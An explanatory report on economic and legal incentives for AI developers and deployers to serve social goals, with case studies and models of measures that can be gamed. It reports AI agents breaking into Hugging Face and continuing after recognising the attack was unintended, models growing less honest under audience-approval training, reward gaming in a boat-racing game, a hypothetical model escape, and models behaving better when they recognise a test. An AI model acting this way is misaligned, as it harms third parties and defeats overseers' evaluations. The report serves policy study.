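# Incentives for AI developers and users to serve social goals

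## What social alignment means and whose decisions affect it

Incentives for socially aligned artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, contracts, payments and public pressures that give the builders and users of AI systems a reason to consider how those systems affect everyone else. They include liability for harm, insurance, fines, independent safety checks, conditions in purchasing contracts, subsidies and fear of a bad reputation. Governments and markets already apply these incentives to drug makers, banks and nuclear plants, and much of the evidence about which ones work comes from that experience.

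AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to, but the term doesn't specify which people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a chapter for a handbook of AI governance, distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It has social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects, so a system can have direct alignment without social alignment.

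Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three senses of "alignment" in the machine-learning literature: reliably doing the task the developer intended, not making harmful social trends worse, and not pursuing goals that could end with AI taking control from people. The first two roughly match direct and social alignment. Work that serves one sense can set back another. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which researchers who fear a takeover may not want without other safeguards. Anyone who offers to pay for alignment therefore has to specify which sense they mean.

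### The hiring tool and the recommender

Korinek and Balwit explain their distinction with two invented cases. In one, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data because he wants no racial bias. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased choices. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program does not meet Ted's own goal.

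Mark builds a recommender, the software that selects which posts a social network shows each person, and sets it to maximise engagement (clicks, replies, time spent). It succeeds, but Mark learns that it is also sharply increasing political polarisation, and he leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment because the recommender does what Mark set it to do but harms other people.

In another version of the chapter's recommender example, the system causes the same polarisation, but Mark is dismayed by it. Korinek and Balwit class this version as a direct failure, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, but the remedy depends on what Mark wants. If he is dismayed, he needs a better way to specify his wishes, whereas if he is indifferent, he needs a reason to want something else. Outsiders will struggle to tell which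 he is, since anyone can claim to be dismayed. Better evidence is whether he acts to reduce the polarisation once he knows about it, and how much engagement he will give up to do so.

Better engineering does not solve the problem when Mark is indifferent, at least if the engineers work for him. If angry posts hold people's attention, a more accurate recommender will find more of them. Engineers could design a less hostile feed that is nearly as engaging, so Mark would give up less by avoiding the harm. But he would still have to choose to install it, and he has no reason to if he would lose anything by doing so.

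Evidence from real platforms only partly supports this account. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It is less clear whether such a feed also polarises people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement and made people's views on policy and current events more conservative. It had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, the gap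 between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

The conflict with the owner's interest also varies by platform. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used five alternative rankings to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. This doesn't prove that X could have made more money with a different ranking, because time spent is not the same as profit and participants reported slightly worse experiences overall. Still, it looks as though Mark's dilemma exists only on some platforms. Where the less harmful design costs the operator nothing, telling the operator about it may be enough, and incentives can be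 kept for the other cases. The measured effects are also far smaller than the "stark" increase in the invented case, which matters for how strong the incentives should be.

Language models show a similar tendency. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users. For social media posts, one trained model beat its original version in about 57.5% of contests, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Explicit instructions to stay truthful did not prevent this kind of drift. Harmful behaviour rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. In the two exceptions, the other model's social media disinformation fell. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because the audience was itself a language model and most of the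 harms started from low rates.

### From the developer to the third party

Economists call someone who hands over a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. The usual example is an employer and a worker. Because the worker has their own aims and the employer cannot watch everything, the employer relies on pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. In direct alignment the operator is the principal and the AI system is the agent, while in social alignment the principal is society.

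Korinek and Balwit describe the normal arrangement as social alignment "by extension", in which society imposes norms on operators, and operators pass them on to their systems. This works if operators comply with the norms and their systems do what the operators want. Korinek and Balwit argue that when either condition fails, society should also impose norms on the AI systems, for instance by requiring lending software to be unbiased whatever the lender prefers.

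LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that even an agent who shares the principal's goals can go wrong if the principal cannot see what the agent does, judge its abilities beforehand, or prove to a court or regulator what happened. Society has all three problems with an AI company.

For simplicity, Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system. They note that these roles could belong to different parties, and in practice they often do.

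The developer trains a model and supplies it to others. It chooses the training data and objectives, how much testing to do, which requests the model should refuse, and when to release it. The deployer builds the model into a product or service and decides what job the model does, which accounts and tools it can reach, and whether a person reviews its work. The deployer's choices can undo the developer's efforts to make the model behave well. For example, combining well-behaved agents into a team may lead to worse behavior. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which teams of AI agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents given the same tasks.

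The user gives the system its instructions and decides what to do with the answer. A third party is someone who did not sell, buy or use the system but is harmed by it. Third parties decide almost nothing except whether to complain or sue afterwards.

One American lawsuit involves most of the parties in this chain. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, for alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday supplies the software and employers choose to use it, but applicants have no say in either decision. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Bloomberg Government's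 *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the court let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective action in May 2025. The law firm Duane Morris notes that a further ruling in June 2026, on Workday's motion to dismiss, did not settle the merits. When several parties are involved, each can blame the next, and an incentive aimed at one of them does little if another made the decision that mattered.

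### Externalities, precautions and incentives

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Mark's polarisation is one, and so is the privacy people lose to a surveillance system. Externalities can also be good. For example, a tool that speeds up scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to the company that sells it.

A precaution is any step that takes money, time or effort and lowers the chance or size of harm, such as testing, monitoring or delay. The developer bears the full burden of a precaution but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to take too few precautions, and the shortfall grows with the gap between the developer's benefit and society's. An incentive is anything that changes what someone gains or loses by a choice, such as a fine for skipping a test or a contract that goes only to companies that pass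 it.

Korinek and Balwit ask that decisions about AI systems take externalities into account, but the aim is not to eliminate them all. They allow that a system may be well worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Society has also chosen to permit some losses. For example, a company that improves its AI takes customers from its rivals, and competition law mostly encourages it to.

Failures of direct alignment can also harm third parties. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann (2026) recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the evaluator METR called this a "misalignment incident". Some of the agents carried on after recognising that nobody had intended the attack. OpenAI did not want it to happen, but the victim was another company. Incentives therefore matter even for developers that sincerely want to prevent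 such failures, because they may spend too little on prevention when they bear only some of the harm.

### Whose goals count

All of this assumes that society has goals, but people disagree about them, and voting does not reliably resolve the disagreement. Suppose three people rank three options, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that any method of combining individual rankings that meets a few modest conditions can produce an inconsistent group ranking, unless it lets one person dictate the result.

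Korinek and Balwit use a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. People may agree that A is better than B and better than C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A system is socially aligned if its choices never go against a comparison on which people agree. Lowering the standard from unanimity to near-unanimity yields more comparisons but overrules a few dissenters. Small groups can usually agree on more than large ones. Humanity as a whole agrees on little, though plausibly on avoiding extinction.

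Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm behind X's feed moved opinion to the right. People will disagree about whether that is a harm, so the partial ordering can't rank it. Hatred between the parties is closer to something that nearly everyone wants less of, although Stray and colleagues stress that they want to make political conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. A rule against increasing that hatred is therefore much easier to justify than a rule against moving opinion to the right.

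One objection to such incentives is that whoever sets them also chooses the goals, including which harms count and how much agreement is enough. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruistic operator who misjudges what society wants "would become a dictator". The same is true of a regulator, an insurer or a very large customer. LaCroix argues that as more people's values are counted, those people have less in common, until they share only words like "justice" and "welfare", which are too vague to steer a system. The people who build, sell and regulate AI also have far more influence over its goals than those who only live with the results.

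The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose agreeing on a fair process instead of on values. Großmann replies that this only moves the dispute to what makes a process fair. LaCroix thinks agreed procedures reduce conflict over who has authority, but doubts that they can be fully legitimate while power and expertise are so unequal. Großmann also worries that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. A recommender system is the clearest example, because the people who see its recommendations are also the people who have a say in how it should work.

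The objection is sound, but it applies equally to doing nothing, because without an incentive the operator's goals prevail by default. It does support being modest about targets by starting with harms that almost everyone recognises, such as fraud or break-ins, publishing the goal, and giving the people affected a way to contest it. It also supports fixing the standard in advance. Großmann notes that negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and warns that the term "misalignment" explains nothing if it is applied after the fact to every bad outcome.

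Designing an incentive then takes four steps:

1. Find the gap. Identify a harm or benefit that the decision-maker does not feel, and work out which party in the chain is making the decision.
2. Choose a measure. It has to stand in for the social goal, and Mark's engagement figures are a reminder of what happens when a system pursues the number alone.
3. Arrange the check. Someone other than the company under the incentive must find out what it actually did, and needs both the access and a reason to report honestly.
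4. Attach the consequence. The payment or penalty has to reach the party that can act differently, and be large enough that it does.

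## Finding where private rewards depart from social goals

Private rewards depart from social goals when society would gain more from a precaution than it costs, but the party that would have to pay for it would not. These cases can be found by asking, for a particular harm, who suffers it, who could prevent it most cheaply, and what that party currently loses if it happens.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10bn disaster for third parties. Extra testing and monitoring would cost $40m a year and cut that chance to 0.5%. The victims can't protect themselves, so the developer is the cheapest party to act. The precaution would save society an expected $50m a year (0.5% of $10bn), which is more than it costs.

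The developer does a different sum. It has only $2bn that courts can reach, and it has no reason to fear damages beyond that (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof). The precaution lowers its expected bill for damages from $20m a year to $10m. That saves it at most $10m, and less if some victims never sue or lose in court, so it declines. The shortfall is what an incentive has to make up:

shortfall = cost of the precaution − (fall in the chance of harm × the loss the developer would bear)

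= $40m − (0.5% × $2bn) = $30m a year

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly. A 1% yearly risk means one disaster a century on average, so any company's record is too short to show that its risk has fallen to 0.5%. Yet whether the testing is worth its cost depends on the probabilities. If testing cuts the chance of disaster by only 0.3 percentage points, society gains $30m from testing that costs $40m, and the developer is right to refuse. The example also leaves out the future profits a bankrupt developer would lose. Counting them would narrow the gap between private and social incentives.

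### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

Many economists would expect gaps like this to be rare, because markets already reward safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the reasoning: buyers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a risky one or refuse it, and a company that releases one damages its reputation. On this view, even a developer that cares only about profit will invest in safety.

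How much liability matters depends on who gets hurt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. Customers who expect trouble can buy elsewhere, but third parties don't have that option because they aren't buying the product. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, reviews the economic literature and concludes that market pressure serves much of the purpose of liability for product accidents, but that liability matters far more for non-product accidents.

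Size and frequency matter too. Trout's own examples, with rough answers to the three questions, show how much the developer's position varies.

| Harm | Who suffers | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply | What that party now loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a customer faulty advice | The customer | The developer, or the deployer that gave the chatbot the job | Sales and reputation, soon and often |
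| A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major platform | The business that bought the agent, and its users | The developer, or the buyer if it could have reviewed the code | A large customer and perhaps a lawsuit, but rarely |
| A model reproduces copyrighted material | The copyright owner | The developer | Whatever the owner can win in court |
| A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | People with no link to the developer | The developer | Damages, up to what it can pay |

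The market argument is most convincing for the first row. Language models sometimes invent facts, which annoys customers and makes banks and other cautious buyers slow to adopt them. Solving the problem would win a developer business, so developers work on it without being legally required to. Preventing the escape in the last row wins almost no customers, because an escape is rare and uncertain, and the harm would fall on other people.

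Even for product accidents, market pressure works only if buyers notice the harm. Trout reports that companies take less care when buyers find it harder to judge safety, and Askell and colleagues expect most AI buyers to judge it poorly. Users may even prefer a worse answer if it flatters them.

El and Zou trained models to persuade an audience that couldn't check what it heard. The models learned from whichever of two messages most of 20 simulated people preferred. In a second method, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. With this method, Meta's Llama model beat its untrained version in about 56% of sales contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In elections, it won about 55% of the vote, while disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% of its statements and populist rhetoric from 23% to 25%.

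The sales result also held for real people. El and Zou asked them which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and they picked the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925. But they saw only descriptions, so a false claim couldn't lead to returns or bad reviews. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone when the product information gave no material. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice and punish such inventions.

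Winning and lying are also less closely linked than the headline figures imply. Alibaba's Qwen model gained almost nothing from sales training, winning at most 50.5% of contests, yet its misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. Llama's social media posts, the exception mentioned earlier, became more popular even as their disinformation fell. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is Llama's and the second is Qwen's, from a different training method. Llama's own disinformation in the election task rose by 26%, so the mix-up does not exaggerate the problem. The experiments support the modest conclusion that training a model to please an audience often makes it somewhat less honest, whether or not the dishonesty is what wins.

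Markets therefore reward safety best when the harm is frequent, falls on the customer and is easy to trace to the product. An extra incentive to prevent such harms may pay developers for what they would have done anyway. The market reward is weaker when any of these conditions fails, and all three fail in the $10bn example.

### How the reward reaches the developer

When people use a model through a deployer's product, any market reward for safety can reach the developer only through the price of access. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much of that reward the developer receives. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same model as a customer service chatbot. A customer asks one agency's chatbot about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers.

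The developer moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. Each deployer then bargains with it separately over the access fee. Next, each deployer decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data, and finally they all compete for customers. Only deployers pay for accidents, through lost reputation or regulators' penalties. A deployer's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

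where *n* is the developer's safety investment, *k* is the deployer's own, and *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The number *b* sets how expensive avoidable accidents are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general safety data suits each deployer's task less well than the deployer's own.

Competing deployers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. Those customers add to its own sales, but they aren't new customers for the industry. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five deployers whose products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, a given cut in costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the deployer that makes it as to the industry.

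In the same five-deployer case, deployers still spend slightly less on safety than would be best for companies and customers together, so the products are not too safe. Even that benchmark leaves out the harm accidents do to customers. More competition does not always help, because as deployers join the market, each one sells less and so gains less from its own safety spending.

The developer has the opposite problem, because its safety work helps every deployer but it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training would cost the developer $8m and save each of ten deployers $1m. The training would save the deployers $10m in total, but a developer with half the bargaining power can raise its fees by only $5m in total, so it doesn't do the training. The deployers would gain by paying for it jointly, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy says only that the developer *may* invest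 too little, because firms acting together would also stop using safety to win customers from each other, and so would want less of it.

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable. If the law shifts some of the existing accident costs from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and safety stays the same. Additional liability increases safety investment if more training can prevent the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business, and safety spending falls as a result. So for harms that someone in the chain already pays for, which company pays may matter less than it seems, at least when the companies can bargain freely over both fees and safety.

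The model covers ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes, so the results don't apply to the $10bn disaster. Deployers in the model pay for safety because accidents cost them money. They have no reason to pay the developer to prevent a harm that costs neither them nor their customers anything.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

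Some precautions, such as having a person check a chatbot's replies, protect only the company that takes them. Research results, however, can be used by other companies too. Trout argues that this problem especially affects AI safety research, because it consists mostly of ideas and methods and the developer has to pay for it before knowing whether it works.

Suppose the $40m in the running example pays for a research team whose findings five similar developers could all use. Each could save up to $10m in damages, for a total of $50m, which is more than the research costs even without counting benefits to anyone else. But no developer will fund it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do so. A developer could keep its findings secret to avoid helping competitors, but then the competitors' systems would remain just as dangerous.

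In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, by subject. The largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training. That work began as safety research but also makes chatbots more helpful, so a developer can recover its cost from customers. None of the papers were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another or about limiting the damage from a model that its developer doesn't trust.

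Delaney and colleagues asked whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product would reward each kind of research. They expected three subjects to stay neglected without outside money: interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and models deliberately built to misbehave so that safety methods can be tested on them. Together, these subjects had three papers.

The second-largest group, 19 papers on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), fits the theory less well because anyone can copy that work. Delaney and colleagues mention possible reasons for it, including that laws may require companies to explain their systems' decisions and that all three companies began partly as efforts to reduce AI risks. The count also leaves out unpublished work and doesn't reflect how much each paper cost, which can vary widely. It is stronger evidence that companies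 favor safety research that is useful to them than that they hold back research for fear of being copied. This gives funders a reason to look first at subjects that don't improve any product.

### Races for market share

A developer may skip a precaution because it takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

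A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

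s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because skimping then does less to decide who wins. Setting μ to 1, so that capability and safety vary over the same range, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
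| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages are useful for their pattern, not as forecasts. The last column is always the worse of the two because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Publishing how far each developer has got could therefore increase the danger, even though openness helps customers and regulators in other ways. The teams in this model take the risk even though a disaster would be as bad for them as any outcome they can imagine. So a race can produce too little safety even when the companies themselves bear the harm.

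Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, apply the idea to ordinary companies. If one developer cuts testing to move faster, its rivals do the same to keep up, and they finish in roughly the same order with more dangerous products. They would all rather have kept the original testing. Companies in a price war also wish they had not competed, but customers benefit, so the case for intervening depends on harm to other people rather than on the companies' regret.

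Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If so, racing does the most damage where those incentives are weak.

The race argument also assumes that being first brings a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not. A company that comes later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. The race may also have no end, so that any leader has to keep working to stay ahead. But even a mistaken belief in the advantage can lead companies to race. Trout points out that the heads of several AI companies describe advanced AI as a turning point for humanity, and they will presumably act on that belief.

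Evidence that racing has reduced safety work is weaker. Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. These suggest that many well-informed people think there is too little safety work, but they don't show that competition is the cause or how much more safety work there would be without it.

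In the running example, a race adds to the shortfall if the extra testing delays a release. Suppose the delay costs the developer $25m a year in profit as customers go to a rival. Its shortfall rises from $30m to $55m. Society loses much less than $25m, because most of those customers still get a similar product and the rival earns the profit instead. If every developer had to do the same testing, none would fall behind its rivals by doing it, and most of the $25m loss would disappear. The original $30m would remain, because the harm would still fall on people the developer can't fully compensate.

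## Choosing measures that are hard to game

A government could pay the developer in the running example the $30m a year that would make the extra testing worthwhile. But the government can't observe the risk directly, so it has to pay for something it can measure, such as a score on a safety test. Raising the score may then be cheaper for the developer than lowering the risk.

### Two tasks and one measure

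Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one. Their main example is teaching. Teachers can drill pupils in basic skills, which show up in test scores, or encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which don't. On a fixed salary, most teachers do some of each. If a school adds a bonus for test scores, teachers drill more, until the bonus no longer makes up for the effort of another hour. Because their time and energy are limited, the extra drilling makes it more of a burden to spend an hour encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and the bonus doesn't reward that hour, so they do less of it.

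Now suppose the government pays an AI developer for capability, which benchmarks measure, and has no measure of safety. For every ten engineers the bonus adds to capability work, the developer hires five and moves five from safety. A capability engineer is worth $1m a year to society and a safety engineer $3m. Society gains $10m and loses $15m, even before anyone pays the new engineers. The best bonus for each extra capability engineer is

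bonus = value of capability work − (safety work lost per unit of capability work gained × value of safety work)

= $1m − (0.5 × $3m) = −$0.5m a year

If a safety engineer were worth $1.2m, the best bonus would be $0.4m, and at $2m it would be zero. A negative bonus would charge the developer for capability, and the developer could avoid the charge by making its model do badly on the benchmark. Where the best bonus would be negative, the best available option may therefore be no bonus, however accurate the benchmark is. A noisy benchmark lowers the best bonus further if the developer dislikes risk, because part of its pay then depends on luck.

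Rewarding one task reduces effort on another when the two compete for the same people and time, but increases it when they help each other. For example, research on human feedback made chatbots both safer and more useful, so paying for usefulness probably led to more of this research.

A government can't set the reward for capability to zero, because customers already pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. The principal can restrict the competing activity directly, or give the measurable tasks to some workers and the rest to others. An AI company might apply the second by having a safety team whose budget and salaries don't depend on product launches. Even within safety, though, a regulator that rewards a low rate of harmful answers, which are easy to count, may get less work on containing a model that misbehaves.

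### Rules with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the gaps in a rule will never close, even if we measure more things and write a longer rule. People who write contracts can't foresee every circumstance, and thinking through and drafting each clause is expensive. Courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. A party who spots a gap may keep quiet because it benefits them.

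Most of these reasons also apply to the objectives that engineers give AI systems. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable. They compare a robot with a human mover, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the mover walks around it. The mover's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the mover knows that breaking one is bad manners and that courts and employers would treat it as a fault.

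A rule for AI developers needs a revision date and somebody with the authority to fill its gaps later. It also helps to ban evasion in general terms. The US Clean Air Act forbids any part that would "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" a car's emission controls, so it covers cheating by software without mentioning software. But honest companies can't be sure what general language allows. A reasonable compromise is to combine specific tests for ordinary cases with a general ban on defeating them.

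### Procedures, tests and outcomes

An incentive can depend on whether a company followed a procedure, how its product did on a test, or whether harm occurred. Near misses, incidents that did little damage but could have done a great deal, are a fourth possibility. Roughly, they compare like this:

| What earns the reward or penalty | Cost of checking | Delay | Noise | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
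| Following a procedure | Low, mostly records and visits | Short | Low, but the procedure may not reduce harm | Easy to do for show |
| Test results | Moderate, and high for realistic tests | Short | Moderate | Easy if the company knows the test |
| Harm that occurs | Low until something happens, then high | Often years | Very high if the harm is rare | Hard for large harms, easier for small or untraceable ones |
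| Near misses | Moderate, needs logs and reports | Months | Moderate | Easy to hide |

For frequent harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice, outcomes are usually the best measure, because there are many cases to count and the company is free to find the cheapest remedy. Outcomes are a poor guide to the risk of a rare $10bn disaster. If a careful developer has a 0.5% yearly risk of disaster and a careless one has a 1% risk, there is only about a 9% chance that the careless developer will have the worse record after ten years, because most likely neither will have had a disaster.

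Suppose a careless developer causes a disaster once every 100 years on average, and a careful one once every 200 years. If there are 100 near misses for every disaster, the careless developer averages one near miss a year and the careful one averages one every two years. After ten years, the careless developer will have had more near misses about 88% of the time. Near misses are therefore the better measure when disasters are too rare to count, as long as both have the same causes and someone besides the developer can discover the near misses. Without an outside check, rewarding developers for having few near misses discourages reporting, as does making them pay damages for near misses. It is safer to reward prompt reporting and repair, and to penalise concealment.

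Paying for a procedure makes sense when there is good evidence that it works. The government could pay its $30m once the developer proves it has done the testing. The government would then bear the risk that the testing prevents too little harm to be worth its cost.

### Heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see risks that weren't in the data. A surgeon could therefore lower their published rate by operating better or by turning away patients who were riskier than the data showed.

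*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used records of elderly patients to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994. It measured how sick patients were by the hospital spending on them in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed in the other states, so surgeons in those two states were operating on healthier people.

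The study also covered everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Doctors can't easily choose who has a heart attack, so the results for this group include the effect on patients whom surgeons turned away. Healthier patients had more bypasses but no clear benefit. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a significant increase in only one of two versions of the analysis.

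When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had surgery, as earlier research and the report cards themselves had, deaths seemed to fall by about one percentage point, which made the report cards look like a success. The report cards did have one real benefit, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. The study covers only the first few years, and surgeons may have improved later. Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who gets an operation. For AI, that means counting all of a developer's models and uses, including those it would prefer to leave out.

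### Crash tests

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, began testing cars by crashing them at 40 mph so that only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Manufacturers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating of "good".

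IIHS then took seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the passenger's side caved in 13 inches further than the driver's side had, and the door opened. The RAV4 and one other vehicle looked different on the two sides with their bumper covers removed. Two more looked symmetrical but were also much weaker on the passenger's side.

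This case is milder than the surgeons' because drivers really were safer, and every car has a driver. IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that was faster. But its test often led companies to strengthen only the side it tested, though there is no sign that anyone set out to cheat.

IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. The Truth About Cars reported in *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) that no midsize car in the first official results had a poor or marginal structure. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*). These were different vehicles, so the comparison is rough. A cheaper solution is to test one side without saying in advance which it will be. Mays notes in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS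 picks the side at random when it tests roofs, which gives companies a reason to strengthen both.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during an official test. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure, according to the government's account quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

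Ordinary checks missed Volkswagen's defeat devices for years. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that companies did most of the follow-up testing themselves and that EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the cars passed them.

University researchers made the discovery by putting portable instruments in three cars and driving them around California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one car exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, though both met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met the standard on the road, except on hilly routes, so the standard was achievable. Volkswagen first blamed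 a software fault. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3bn in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements.

### How well AI safety tests predict behaviour in use

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without any engineer intending it to. If it then behaves better than usual, the developer may receive a reward for safety that its model doesn't have, and may not realise that the test result is misleading.

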